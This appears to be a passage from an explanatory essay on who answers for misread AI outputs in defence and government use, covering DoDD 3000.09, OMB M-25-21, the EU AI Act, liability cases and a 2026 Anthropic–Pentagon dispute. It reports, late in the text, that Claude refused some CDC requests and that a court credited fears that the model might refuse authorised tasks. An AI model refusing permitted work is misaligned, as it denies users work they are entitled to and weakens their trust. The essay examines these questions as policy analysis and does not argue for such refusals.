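The Department of Defense's main rule on readable displays is in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The directive requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status. Patriot's "ready" setting in 2003 would probably have failed this standard.

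The 2023 version of the directive, available on the Department of Defense's website, also requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. In an annotated copy, Scharre (2023) notes that this requirement was new and links it to the spread of deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain.

The directive has no test for "readily understandable", such as the share of trained operators who must read a display correctly, and the interface rule does not mention error rates. The Arms Control Association also points out that the directive never defines the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that operators must be able to exercise over the use of force. The rule is about weapons, so software such as Maven, which helps people choose targets for other units to strike, may well fall outside it.

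For most other federal uses, the main rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI counts as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, monitor them, and train operators to interpret the output. They had a year to comply or stop using the systems, although an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

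The agency bears these duties, but it has to get the information from the builder by contract. The memo also exempts national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence work, weapons and the command of military forces. DHS lists Mobile Fortify in its public AI inventory, which suggests it does not treat the phone app as exempt. If so, an immigration officer using the app has a stronger claim to training under these rules than a planner choosing targets.

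### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out a much more detailed duty to inform. It calls the builder a "provider" and the organisation that uses the system a "deployer", and its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems.

- **Article 13** requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The instructions must give the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance on particular groups of people.
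- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also tell the provider about serious incidents, though police forces need not hand over sensitive operational data.

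Together these articles would require most of the entries on the officer's sheet. But Article 13 requires builders to inform the organisation, so the instructions could still reach a supervisor and never get to the officer. Article 14's demand for awareness also offers limited protection, since people in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment tended to follow labels they had been told to ignore.

The Act's firmer rules concern face recognition. Two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote search before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border work where it would be disproportionate. Police also may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match in recorded footage. This rule resembles Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams, and it doesn't depend on officers recognizing their own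 bias.

Many police and border systems count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, including face recognition searches and tools that assess the reliability of evidence, but one-to-one passport checks do not. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have covered a target database like the one behind the Minab strike. Baggage scanners come under separate aviation security law, and the European Commission only has to take requirements such as those in Articles 13 and 14 into account when it writes technical rules for the scanners.

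Müller and colleagues note that the Act has no separate category for integrators. An integrator that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. But an integrator might change what an alert means to users, for instance by sending it to a different screen, without substantially modifying the system under the Act's definition.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them for most police and border systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in certain regulated products to 2028.

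### The builder or the organisation that uses it

People who would hold the builder responsible point out that it ran the tests, hears about failures from many customers and can correct a confusing display for all of them at once. The principal at Kenwood High School couldn't have worked out how often Omnilert's software mistakes other objects for guns. Liability would also give builders a reason to look for misreadings, whereas a builder that can blame its users has little reason to fix a vague manual.

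The argument for holding the fielding organisation responsible is that it decides how the system is used. It sets the threshold and decides who receives an alert and how long they have to respond. It may also be the only party allowed to see what happened afterwards. In war, commanders have a legal duty to verify targets, and they can't pass that duty to a supplier. Another argument is that voters can remove the politicians who direct an army but not the managers of a software company.

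Both arguments are persuasive, but they apply to different mistakes. If the builder knew that its scanner missed half of all blades and kept quiet, it should answer for an officer's misplaced trust. The airport should answer if the builder warned it and it still used the scanner as its only check for knives. A warning has to come in time. Palantir's statement after Minab that it was not responsible for the underlying data would carry more weight if planners had heard it before the strike. The warning also has to be usable, or builders could protect themselves with a 300-page manual that listed every conceivable failure. Testing whether trained users understood the warning would be better than checking whether somebody delivered it.

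American courts have given military builders some reason to disclose the dangers they know about. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors from liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about but the government did not. A warning to a procurement office could satisfy the last condition even if the crew never saw it.

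There may be no court that can hold anyone liable for a misreading in combat. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claims against both, because American law bars suits over the wartime combat activities of the armed forces. The United States later agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, but the courts in *Koohi* never decided whether the display or the crew was at fault.

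### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the builder of the language model Claude, fought openly with an organisation fielding it over who decides what a system is fit for. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the largely undisputed facts. The military used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

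Anthropic knew how Claude behaved in tests but couldn't directly see how the military used it. The Pentagon knew what soldiers were asking the model to do. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and no technical means of enforcing its terms.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for chatbots. The Pentagon asked to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a January email its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's expertise. That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include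 an "any lawful use" clause.

Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, but argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A builder may be the only one able to give that kind of warning. His case on surveillance was more mixed. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which is a claim about how the model behaves. But it also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and a builder has no special authority on that question.

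The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations a military can conduct. A commander who depends on a model has to know it will work when he needs it. At a meeting in February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. If so, the immediate dispute was mostly about who could rule out those uses.

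Anthropic and the Pentagon might have made more progress by separating warnings from prohibitions. Anthropic could have given commanders written evidence of Claude's failures and left the decision to the Pentagon, which would then have had to answer for ignoring it. This would not have satisfied Anthropic, which told the court that dropping the limits would betray its purpose. A builder that expects a use of its system to kill people by mistake also has a good moral reason to refuse to supply the system for that use, even if the buyer accepts responsibility in writing.

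### The rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March. Lin (2026) said that her order did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the military was using it. It also conceded that the technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

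The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law did not require a bad motive. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused government requests.

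Users can misread an AI system's refusal. In 2025, Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to resolve the problem. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident against Anthropic, but Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC had suspected malice. A message explaining which version was running and why it had refused might have prevented some of the confusion.

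The appeals ruling could make builders less willing to be open about limits, although the majority was concerned with restrictions on what Claude would do, and publishing error rates doesn't restrict what a system does. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that a company that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk the law covers. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or on who would be responsible if it failed.

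On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

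On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms prohibited "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those prohibitions are much broader than the two restrictions at issue in the negotiations, though he may have meant the company's general terms.

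Palantir's Shyam Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. In *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, Stan (2026) reports him saying that staff who build applications choose among models from companies including xAI, OpenAI and Google. A planner could therefore see the same screen while a different model, with different weaknesses, writes the summary. Whoever switches the model needs an up-to-date sheet for each one and has to tell the planner what changed. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't prevent this, and the Pentagon could require the sheets in the same contracts.
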